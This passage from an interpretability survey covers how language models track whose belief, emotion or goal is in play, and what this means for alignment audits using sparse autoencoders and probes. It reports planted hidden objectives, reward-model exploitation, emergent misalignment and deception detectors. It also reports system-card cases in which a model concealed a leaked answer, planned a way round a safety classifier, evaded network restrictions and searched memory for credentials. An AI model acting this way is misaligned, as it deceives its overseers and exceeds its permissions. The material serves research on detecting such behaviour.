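Another option is to approximate ordinary layers with quadratic functions. In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) derive formulas for the quadratic function that best fits an MLP or a gated linear unit, assuming normally distributed inputs. For a network with one hidden layer trained on handwritten digits, a quadratic approximation explained over 95% of the variance in the outputs. Explaining that much variance in a language model wouldn't be enough to show that the approximation preserves binding,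 and the same is true of sparse autoencoders.

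## How models represent whose belief, goal or emotion it is

So far, the attributes have mostly been cities, jobs or colours. Beliefs, goals and emotions also belong to someone, and one conversation may include those of the user, the Assistant (the character the model replies as), people the user describes and characters in a story.

Matching a belief to its owner is harder than matching Alice to Paris, because a belief contains a pairing of its own. If Alice believes the keys are in the drawer, the model has to connect the keys with the drawer, and both with Alice. If Bob believes the keys are on the shelf, the model also has to keep the two contradictory beliefs separate from each other and from where the keys actually are. Suppose the only active latents are "Alice", "Bob", "believes", "keys", "drawer" and "shelf". Even if a reader knows that Alice and Bob disagree and that one of them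 is right, two bits of information are still missing from this list, namely who believes which and who is right.

Texts also often leave beliefs unstated, so the model has to infer them from what each person saw. Whose mental state a phrase describes can depend on who is speaking. For example, "I'm worried" is about the user in a user turn and the Assistant in an Assistant turn.

### Looking up a belief

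*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* traces how models answer questions about short stories. In one story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and Carla then fills an opaque cup with coffee. Neither knows what the other does. The prompt states that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or observe, so the answer is "beer" when the question is what Bob believes the bottle contains and "unknown" when it is what he believes the cup contains.

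Most of the experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which answered about 95% of such questions correctly, compared with 35% for the 8-billion-parameter version. The researchers propose that the model gives each character, container and drink its own ordering ID, such as "second character", and uses these IDs in what they call a lookback. In a lookback, the model copies the same information to two positions. It stores one copy, the address, next to a payload, and the other, the pointer, at a later position. An attention head at that later position uses the pointer to find the address and retrieve the payload.

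For the question "What does Carla believe the cup contains?", there are two lookbacks:

1. While processing the story, the model copies "second character" and "second container" to the activation at "coffee". These are the address, and the payload is the drink's own ID, "second drink".
2. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their IDs to the last position. These are the pointer.
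3. Attention matches the pointer with the address and retrieves "second drink". This is the binding lookback.
4. "Second drink" now serves as a pointer itself, and attention uses it to retrieve the word "coffee". This is the answer lookback.

Patching supports the claim that the model retrieves the drink's ID before the drink. The researchers ran another story, in which Carla and her cup come first and the cup contains tea, and inserted its activation at the last position into the original run. When they did this between layers 34 and 52, the model consistently output "beer". That answer is wrong in both stories, but it is the expected output if the patched activation means "first drink" and the model looks this up in the original story. After layer 56, the output was "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the activation contained the drink itself.

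Other experiments located the earlier steps. The researchers replaced the activation at each drink with the activation at the same word in a story with the two sentences in the opposite order. This changed only the order information, but between layers 33 and 38 it made the model name the other drink. The researchers also replaced the activations at the characters and containers. This alone should change both the address and the pointer, so that they still match, much as Feng and Steinhardt's model still answered correctly after they swapped the binding IDs of both names and countries. The model switched drinks only when the researchers also froze the activations at the drinks, which kept the old address in place.

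In this account, the model marks the owner of a belief with an ID, so the activation at "coffee" needs no feature for "Carla" or "believes". Even if a dictionary had latents for "second character" and "second container", a reader would still have to trace them back to Carla and the cup. There may be no feature for Bob's ignorance of the cup, if the model outputs "unknown" whenever nothing matches. In one experiment, the question contained a name that wasn't in the story, and the model output "unknown". Patching in the activation of a matching name made it output the drink instead.

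These stories are an easy test of belief because no character in them holds a false belief. Each container gets its contents only once, so a character either knows what is inside or has no belief about it. The question "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" therefore has the same answer as "What did Carla put in the cup?" The paper also reports finding the mechanism in BigToM, a dataset whose stories include false beliefs.

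### When one character watches another

Adding the sentence "Bob can observe Carla's actions" changes the answer about Bob and the cup from "unknown" to "coffee". The researchers suggest that the model creates a visibility ID at this sentence and later uses it in a third lookback. They patched activations from a story in which one character can see the other into one in which they can't, and recorded where this changed the answer:

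| Positions patched | Layers at which the answer changes |
|---|---|
| The sentence about who can see whom | 10 to 23 |
| The question and answer | After 31 |
| Both | From 10 onwards |

Between layers 24 and 31, neither patch works by itself. This makes sense if the model is matching a pointer with an address during these layers, since changing only one of them would break the match.

The payload seems to be Carla's ordering ID, but the evidence is preliminary. With only two characters, the experiments can't distinguish "the second character" from "the character who isn't Bob". Either way, Bob's belief depends on information at several positions, which the model may not combine until it processes a question about that belief. Someone who reads only the story's codes might then find everything needed to infer the belief, but not the belief itself.

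### Probes for the beliefs of self and others

Once the model has a specific claim to evaluate, a single direction can indicate whether a character believes it. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, showed this with Mistral-7B-Instruct and stories from BigToM. In one of them, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Each story comes in two versions, and a statement about the pitcher follows:

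| Did Noor see the swap? | Statement | True in the story? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | It contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | It contains oat milk | No | No |
| No | It contains almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | It contains oat milk | No | Yes |

Zhu and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the last two columns from each attention head's output at the final token. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true in the story. For Noor's belief, probes on most heads did no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers reached more than 80% accuracy.

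Noor's belief agrees with the truth if she saw the swap and is the opposite if she didn't, so it depends on a combination of two facts, just as a match between two binding IDs does. If a head's output were only the sum of a vector for "the statement is true" and a vector for "Noor saw the swap", a linear probe could get at most three of the four cases right, or 75%. The best heads exceed that, so their outputs seem to contain the result of combining the two facts, but the margin is small and these heads are the best of about a thousand.

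The "self" in the paper's title is less convincing, because Zhu and colleagues treat what is true in the story as the model's own belief. A probe that detects whether a statement fits a story doesn't show that the model believes anything. The "others" are also limited to one protagonist per story, so the direction could mean "Noor believes this", "the main character believes this" or "someone who missed the change would believe this". The coworker knows about the almond milk, so a probe for the coworker's belief could have helped to separate these meanings, but the study didn't include one.

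To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers added them to the outputs of the most informative heads while the model answered two-option questions about what the protagonist believes. The table shows the share of correct answers. The last column is the share of stories for which the model got both versions right.

| Direction added | Protagonist saw the change | Protagonist didn't see it | Both |
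|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Random | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| "The protagonist believes it" | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Away from "it is true" | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| "The protagonist believes it, but it is false" | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

The direction for the protagonist's belief had almost no effect by itself. The most effective direction contrasted the belief with the facts and came from a probe that predicted both together. In a second model, DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, this direction raised accuracy on false beliefs from 0.47 to 0.74, but the share of stories with both answers right rose only from 0.37 to 0.38. The direction may mostly have changed which option that model tended to choose.

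So the directions in these heads mark whose view it is only by distinguishing a character's view from the facts. A dictionary could represent this distinction with an ordinary latent. But if two characters both have false beliefs, that latent might not show which of them is mistaken about what.

### The present speaker and the other speaker

The clearest evidence of separate directions for different people comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, the researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who feels it. To get one vector per emotion, they averaged the activations for that emotion, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed directions that also varied in neutral text.

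An emotion vector such as "calm" can be active for the user, the Assistant or a fictional character, and the position where it is active often shows whose emotion it is. In eight prompts where the user's emotion differed from the one the Assistant would be expected to express, the vectors' activity at the colon after "Assistant" predicted the emotional tone of the reply with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation was 0.59 for their activity at the end of the user's message.

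To look for directions that do distinguish people, the researchers generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, with a randomly chosen emotion for each. They then computed four vectors for every emotion:

| | On the human's turns | On the Assistant's turns |
|---|---|---|
| Human's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| Assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

For each emotion, the two present-speaker vectors were very similar, as were the two other-speaker vectors, but the present-speaker vectors were nearly perpendicular to the other-speaker vectors. The model therefore has one direction for "the person speaking is angry" and another for "the person they are talking to is angry". The researchers found no significant sign of a direction for "the Assistant is angry", although they can't rule one out. Replacing the human and the Assistant with "Person 1"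 and "Person 2" gave the same pattern. *Slot Machines* reported something similar for traits, with separate directions for the current and the previous entity.

Even with latents for all of these directions, merging the codes from a whole conversation would hide who is angry. If the user is angry and the Assistant is calm, the latents for "present speaker angry" and "other speaker calm" are active on the user's turns, and those for "present speaker calm" and "other speaker angry" are active on the Assistant's turns. If the user is calm and the Assistant is angry, the same four latents are active, but on the opposite turns. In a group chat, even keeping the codes separate by turn may not be enough, because "other speaker" could refer to several people.

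The other-speaker vectors resemble echo features. Emotions with similar present-speaker vectors also have similar other-speaker vectors, as they would if a single rotation mapped every present-speaker vector to its counterpart. But this is weak evidence for a rotation, because emotions like fear and anxiety would probably be close together in almost any representation of emotions.

The other-speaker vectors also seem to contain a reaction to the other speaker's emotion, which an exact copy wouldn't. The present-speaker vectors closest to "other speaker angry" are "sorry", "guilty" and "docile", with cosine similarities of 0.33 to 0.36. Sofroniew and colleagues added some of the vectors while Claude answered the message "Hi, Claude." With "present speaker nervous", it replied hesitantly that it didn't know whether it should say anything. With "other speaker nervous", it told the user not to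 worry. They single out six emotions with clear effects of this kind, but some of the other replies were incoherent, and they tried only this one message.

### Emotions the model retrieves when needed

To study people who are only described in a text and have no turns of their own, the researchers wrote 16 texts that gave two people different emotions and then mentioned both again. At the second mention of each person, the vector for that person's emotion was weak in early layers and stronger in later ones, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low.

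The model evidently retrieved the right emotion for each person. The vector doesn't indicate whose emotion it is, so a reader can tell only from the word at which it is active. The experiment doesn't show how attention retrieved the right emotion. Binding IDs and a lookback are obvious candidates, but neither would appear in a list of the emotion latents.

The researchers also searched for a direction that represents a character's emotion throughout a text, even when the conversation is about something else. They trained a probe to distinguish 15 emotions in dialogues where a character expressed an emotion, hid it or had no occasion to show it. Its accuracy was between 39% and 83%, depending on the type of dialogue, where chance is 6.7%. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated the probe most strongly contained little recognisable emotion, so it had probably learned quirks of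 the training dialogues. The researchers conclude that if the model does keep a lasting representation of a character's emotion, it is either nonlinear or implicit in the keys and values that attention can use later. In either case, a sparse autoencoder might have no latent for "the user is still upset".

Attributing an emotion to whoever's turn it is can also be misleading. When Claude wrote a monologue for a fictional AI that had developed its own goals, the "guilty" vector was active on the Assistant's turn, although the guilt belonged to the character. When a user reported feeling great after taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, the "terrified" vector was more active on the user's message than when the dose was 1,000 mg, even though the user wasn't afraid. The vector seems to have reflected the danger of the situation.

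Researchers averaged a model's activations over dialogues in which a speaker concealed an emotion. The resulting vectors, which they call emotion deflection vectors, had little in common with the ordinary vectors for the same emotions. The anger deflection vector was active when people said they weren't angry in situations where they might well be. A latent labelled "anger" could therefore represent anger that someone shows or anger that someone denies.

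### User models and the Assistant persona

According to Sofroniew and colleagues, Chen and colleagues found that language models maintain a "user model" of more lasting traits, such as age, gender and socioeconomic status, which researchers can read and change. A direction for age could represent the age of the user or of the person under discussion. A conversation in which a young user asks for advice about a grandparent would help to distinguish these possibilities.

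They also cite Lu and colleagues, who found that the default Assistant persona is a blend of character types the model learned during pretraining, when it learns to predict ordinary text. On this view, training a model to be an assistant selects a region in an existing space of characters. The model would then represent the Assistant's traits with the same directions it uses for the traits of anyone else it writes about.

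The emotion vectors are consistent with this. Just before the Assistant's replies, "brooding" and "reflective" were more active in the finished model than in the pretrained-only version, while "playful" and "exuberant" were less active. The changes were much the same for neutral and emotionally challenging prompts (correlation 0.90). The Assistant's temperament thus shows up in how active the shared vectors are on its turns. But the researchers used the same vectors for both versions, so this comparison couldn't have revealed a new direction specific to the Assistant.

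There is even less evidence about goals. BigToM's stories include the protagonist's goal, but Zhu and colleagues probed only for beliefs, and none of these experiments varied whose goal it was. Researchers could easily adapt the dialogue method by giving each speaker a random goal instead of a random emotion. Adding a third speaker would also show whether the model represents the owner of a goal as a particular person or only as someone other than the one speaking.

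## Attributing a goal or trait to the right agent in an audit

In an alignment audit, auditors investigate whether a model has goals or behaviours that its developers didn't intend. Those who use a sparse autoencoder usually look for latents that are unusually active in suspicious transcripts, read their labels, and steer the model with their dictionary vectors. If a "deception" latent is active while the Assistant writes a reply, and steering with it changes how deceptive the replies are, the auditors may conclude that the model was deceiving the user.

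But a "deception" latent could be active for several reasons:

- The Assistant is deceiving the user.
- The Assistant suspects that the user is lying.
- The Assistant is quoting or summarising someone who lied.
- The conversation is about deception, for example in a question about fraud.

Separate directions for the present speaker and the other speaker could help distinguish the first two cases, but an auditor can't assume that a particular latent is that specific.

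### A base-rate example

Suppose an auditor has 10,000 transcripts. The Assistant deceives someone in 1% of them, and someone else, such as the user or a fictional character, does so in another 10%. With some invented rates for the latent, the numbers are:

| Who deceives | Transcripts | Latent active |
|---|---|---|
| The Assistant | 100 | 90 (90%) |
| Someone else | 1,000 | 600 (60%) |

The latent is active in 690 of these 1,100 transcripts, and the Assistant is the deceiver in 90 of those 690, or about 13%. Across all 1,100, the Assistant is the deceiver in 100, or 9%. The latent detects deception well but is weak evidence of who is responsible, because it is only 1.5 times as likely to be active when the Assistant is the deceiver as when someone else is. If it is also active in 5% of the remaining 8,900 transcripts, the Assistant is the deceiver in 8% of all the transcripts where it is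 active.

A stricter threshold helps only if the latent activates more strongly when the Assistant is the deceiver. Separate evidence about which agent is deceiving can help much more. Suppose a second check flags 90% of the Assistant's cases and 10% of the others, and its errors are unrelated to the latent's. That leaves 81 cases of deception by the Assistant and 60 by someone else, so the Assistant's share rises to 57%.

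### Audits of planted goals

Researchers can test auditing methods on models they have given a hidden goal. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They taught a model about errors in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, then trained it to exploit some of these errors. Its hidden objective was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. Four teams that didn't know the objective tried to find it, and three succeeded, using techniques that included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team had no access to the model's internals or its training data.

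A latent for "errors in reward models" could have been active in this model just because its training data described such errors. The model's behaviour gave evidence that it also pursued high scores, since it exploited errors that its training data only described as well as those it had been trained to exploit. The successful teams combined several techniques, so the result doesn't show how much the autoencoders contributed.

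In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured this more directly by giving the same automated auditor different tools. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 hidden behaviours, two ways of instilling them and two ways of teaching the models not to confess. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit counted as successful if any guess was right.

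| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts for the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings for the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. The autoencoder tool ran the model on 50 general prompts, listed the 50 most active latents at each position, and kept only positions where the latents had a common theme. General prompts may not trigger a behaviour that appears only in particular situations. Even a relevant theme can be ambiguous, because latents for "AI regulation" would fit both a model that opposes regulation and one that supports it.

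Sheshadri and colleagues found that the auditor sometimes underused a tool, couldn't tell signal from noise, or failed to turn evidence into a hypothesis. Missing attribute-entity pairings could contribute to the last two problems, but the study didn't test this.

The hidden behaviours also belonged to a character. A system prompt told each model that it was "PRISM-4 from Nexus Research", and half of the models had learned their behaviour from documents describing PRISM-4. A latent related to PRISM-4's flattery could therefore represent knowledge about the character. To show that the training had done more than teach the models about PRISM-4, the researchers checked that the models displayed the behaviour more often than ordinary Llama did.

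How researchers plant a trait also affects what an interpretability tool reveals. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of medical models with planted biases. The J-lens revealed less about a gender bias in models that had kept more of their original chat quality (a correlation of −0.40), and more about a race bias in models with higher accuracy in their own domain (0.49). A tool that finds planted goals may therefore do worse on goals that arise in other ways.

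### Persona features

Fine-tuning a model on bad advice in one area can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. For example, a version of GPT-4o trained on incorrect car advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside such models.

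"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" compares the average activity of 2.1 million latents in GPT-4o on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning. The researchers then steered the original model with each of the 1,000 latents whose activity had increased most, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The most effective, called the "toxic persona" latent, is active on quotes from morally questionable characters in ordinary text and on jailbreaks that tell the model to adopt a persona. Adding its vector made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

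Both models received the same prompts, so the increase couldn't come from differences in what users wrote. The steering experiment also measured the model's own answers to users. The increase in the latent perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones among those tested.

This is good evidence about the fine-tuned models, but one active latent in one transcript doesn't justify the same conclusion. A request for a villain's speech would probably activate the latent in an ordinary model too. The steered answers also resembled those of a comically evil character, so "the model is toxic" and "the model is playing a toxic character" both fit the results. The distinction makes little difference to a user who follows the model's advice.

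Wang and colleagues point out that their audit was relatively easy because they already knew the behaviour, could produce it reliably, and were comparing a model before and after brief fine-tuning.

Anthropic introduced persona vectors in 2025 as another way to find directions for traits. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. Researchers prompt the model to act with and without the trait, then take the mean difference between the two sets of activations. They can use the resulting vector for steering or monitoring. Because the vector comes from the model's own responses, it is more closely tied to the model's behaviour than a label based on passages about other people. But the model is playing a part in these responses, so the vector could mean "the character now speaking has this trait".

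In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested how persona vectors affect destructive actions, such as deleting files without the user's permission. The researchers cut real coding sessions off just before such an action and let the model continue. Steering with vectors for "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical" made the model deliberate more and act destructively less often. Because the test measured the model's own actions, it shows that the vectors affect them, even if the vectors might also represent the traits of other characters.

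### Evaluating deception detectors

To evaluate a deception detector, researchers need examples where they can be confident whether the model is being deceptive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that such examples are lacking. They focus on strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief to achieve something.

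Many existing tests put the model in a fictional role. In one example from the honesty benchmark MASK, a secret service agent knows about a security incident at a facility that stores classified documents, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that the agent stood to attention and assured the President that everything was secure. MASK would count this as dishonest, but the model may have been writing fiction without intending to mislead a real person. Three of the four Google models that Smith and colleagues asked about such prompts rated most of MASK's subsets much less plausible than real system prompts.

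*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that when a prompt gives a character an objective, the model writing the character's actions doesn't necessarily have that objective itself. The model may even invent new ways for the character to hide something without having a deceptive goal of its own.

The examples used to train detectors can be ambiguous too. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) lists pairs of honest and dishonest instructions for training probes. One pair tells the model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person making statements about the world. A probe trained on this pair might learn to detect dishonest characters rather than deception by the model.

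A probe on one model's activations can detect deception by another model. *AgentDecept* (2026) replayed transcripts of Gemini agents through GLM-4.7-Flash and applied a probe for falsification to GLM's activations. A random transcript with falsification scored higher than a random one without it 97.9% of the time. GLM was only reading the transcripts, so its activations must have reflected what Gemini had done. The probe is therefore useful for monitoring Gemini, but a high score on GLM's own transcripts wouldn't by itself show that GLM was trying to deceive anyone.

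The probe also has a practical problem despite its high score. With a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the transcripts with falsification. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%. If false alarms are independent, the 2% threshold would flag about a third of harmless 20-turn transcripts at least once.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a test in which the text doesn't show whether the model is lying. The researchers kept only multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way all ten times. They added a hint that pushed the model towards another answer, and sampled up to 16 responses to get an honest and a deceptive answer to the same question. The speaker and the topic stay the same, so a probe that separates the two answers must be using something else, such as the model's knowledge of the right answer.

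However, the hint might change what the model believes, in which case the second answer is honest. Smith and colleagues found a possible example when they told Gemini it was Qwen, a different model. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen under most questioning, although it readily abandoned MASK roles when told to stop roleplaying. The researchers think the prompt had changed Gemini's belief about its identity.

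One recommendation is to test how a model behaves in closely related situations. For example, a model that lies to achieve something should have less reason to lie if it learns that the listener already knows the truth, while a model that has only learned to give a false answer to a certain cue might still give it.

### White-box evidence in system cards

Developers publish system cards to report how they tested a new model. In February 2026, Anthropic reported using activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder latents to investigate Claude Opus 4.6. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also used latents to monitor transcripts from training on a large scale:

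1. An automated system used pairs of contrasting examples to find latents for chosen concepts, such as deception, reward hacking and distress.
2. For each sampled transcript, the researchers recorded each latent's maximum value and flagged the transcript if this was in the top 1% relative to a reference set.
3. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. The researchers removed groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing a fictional character who invoked it.
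4. They reviewed the most concerning groups by hand.

The maximum value in step 2 doesn't show who was speaking or acting. Step 3 restores some of this information, but only by examining the transcripts. Anthropic doesn't report how many transcripts step 3 removed. That number would help show how often the latents respond to someone else's behaviour.

Comparing latent activity at different positions in a transcript can help, as in one case from an earlier version of the model. The model had been told not to read certain database records, but a search that was accidentally too broad returned the answer to its task. It used the answer without disclosing this and widened its confidence interval to look less suspicious. No concerning latents were active while it wrote the search, but latents for cheating and having privileged information became active once the answer appeared. This change within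 one transcript suggests that the latents were tracking the model's situation, not just the general topic. The model also wrote in its reasoning that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight", which was even clearer evidence of concealment.

Identifying the agent doesn't show what the agent thinks of the action. In another case, a safety classifier blocked the model from adding a dangerous setting to a script. The model agreed with the decision but then planned a workaround. Latents for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active, although the text mentioned none of these. Yet natural-language descriptions of the activations suggested that the model considered the workaround legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the latents showed the model was getting around a check, but not that it thought this was wrong.

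Emotion latents need similar care. A latent for guilt and shame was active when the model planned to empty files because it had no tool for deleting them. The model may have represented its own action as shameful, or only that such actions are often shameful. Anthropic also found that representations of negative emotions respond strongly to a user's distress, so their activity alone doesn't show whose distress they represent.

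Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 addresses whose goal a model was pursuing. Monitoring of internal use found occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately. These occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions and, according to Anthropic, were aimed at completing the user's task rather than any independent goal. A latent for "bypassing restrictions" could be active whether the model was pursuing the user's goal or its own.

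### Swapping the agents

Researchers can test whether a latent is specific to the Assistant by swapping the agents and keeping the content the same. For example, they could write conversations in which either the Assistant or the user has made a mistake in a spreadsheet, and either hides it or admits it. With some invented values, a latent's average activity might be:

| Who made the mistake | Hides it | Admits it |
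|---|---|---|
| The Assistant | 5 | 1 |
| The user | 4 | 1 |

Hiding the mistake raises the latent by 4 for the Assistant and by 3 for the user, so most of the increase reflects concealment regardless of which of them does it. If the user's row contained 1 in both columns, the latent would be specific to the Assistant, at least in these conversations. Versions with a third person or a quoted lie would help rule out other explanations.

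The researchers should compare activations at several positions, such as the user's message, the colon after "Assistant" and the reply. A latent for "the present speaker is hiding something" would be active on different turns in the two versions, but its maximum activation over the conversation could be the same in both.

These conversations would test how a latent responds when the model reads about deception, including deception attributed to the Assistant. To test for the model's own deception, researchers also need transcripts in which the model chose what to say, like the pairs in *Telling FIBS*. They could then run the same transcripts through an earlier version of the model, which didn't write them. If the latent is just as active there, reading the text is enough to explain its activity.

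Steering experiments should likewise record whose behaviour changes. Anthropic usually adds a steering vector at every token position, which could affect every character in a conversation. Researchers could instead steer only on the Assistant's turns, or have the model write a dialogue between several speakers and check whose lines become more deceptive. They should also compare the result with the effect of random vectors. In its tests of whether Mythos Preview recognised evaluations, Anthropic used control vectors from unrelated pairs of sentences, such as sentences about a train arriving or leaving.

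Steering in both directions is also worthwhile. In one coding session, Mythos Preview searched another process's memory for login credentials. Both raising and lowering an "unsafe and risky code" latent reduced this behaviour. The model tried ordinary ways to complete the task when the latent was lowered, and refused more often when it was raised. Anthropic suggests that the latent represents both the risky action and a negative judgement of it. Someone who had only raised the latent might have concluded that it simply makes the model more careful.

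### Uses that don't depend on the agent

A latent can help auditors find deception even if it doesn't identify the agent. In the base-rate example, the latent is active in 1,135 of the 10,000 transcripts, including 5% of the unrelated ones. An auditor who read only those transcripts, about 11% of the total, would find 90% of the cases in which the Assistant deceived someone, and could work out from the text who deceived whom. This works less well if the text doesn't reveal the deception, which is when auditors most need evidence from inside the model.

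Comparing two versions of a model can also provide a warning without pairing a trait with an agent. Wang and colleagues found that the "toxic persona" latent became noticeably more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose above zero only when the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

Latents can also help find the training data behind a behaviour. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) studied four open-weight models and found that steering with individual latents produced misaligned answers in up to 62% of cases. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text related to these latents and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether a latent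 means "the Assistant is a villain" or "this text contains a villain". A search using a latent that was active only for the Assistant would probably have missed these stories.

This approach doesn't always work. Anthropic had difficulty linking changes in Mythos Preview's behaviour to particular latents, partly because the effects of steering with a latent often changed during post-training. In some cases, the researchers found the responsible training data by searching for key phrases or commands from the unwanted behaviour, a method that required no autoencoder.
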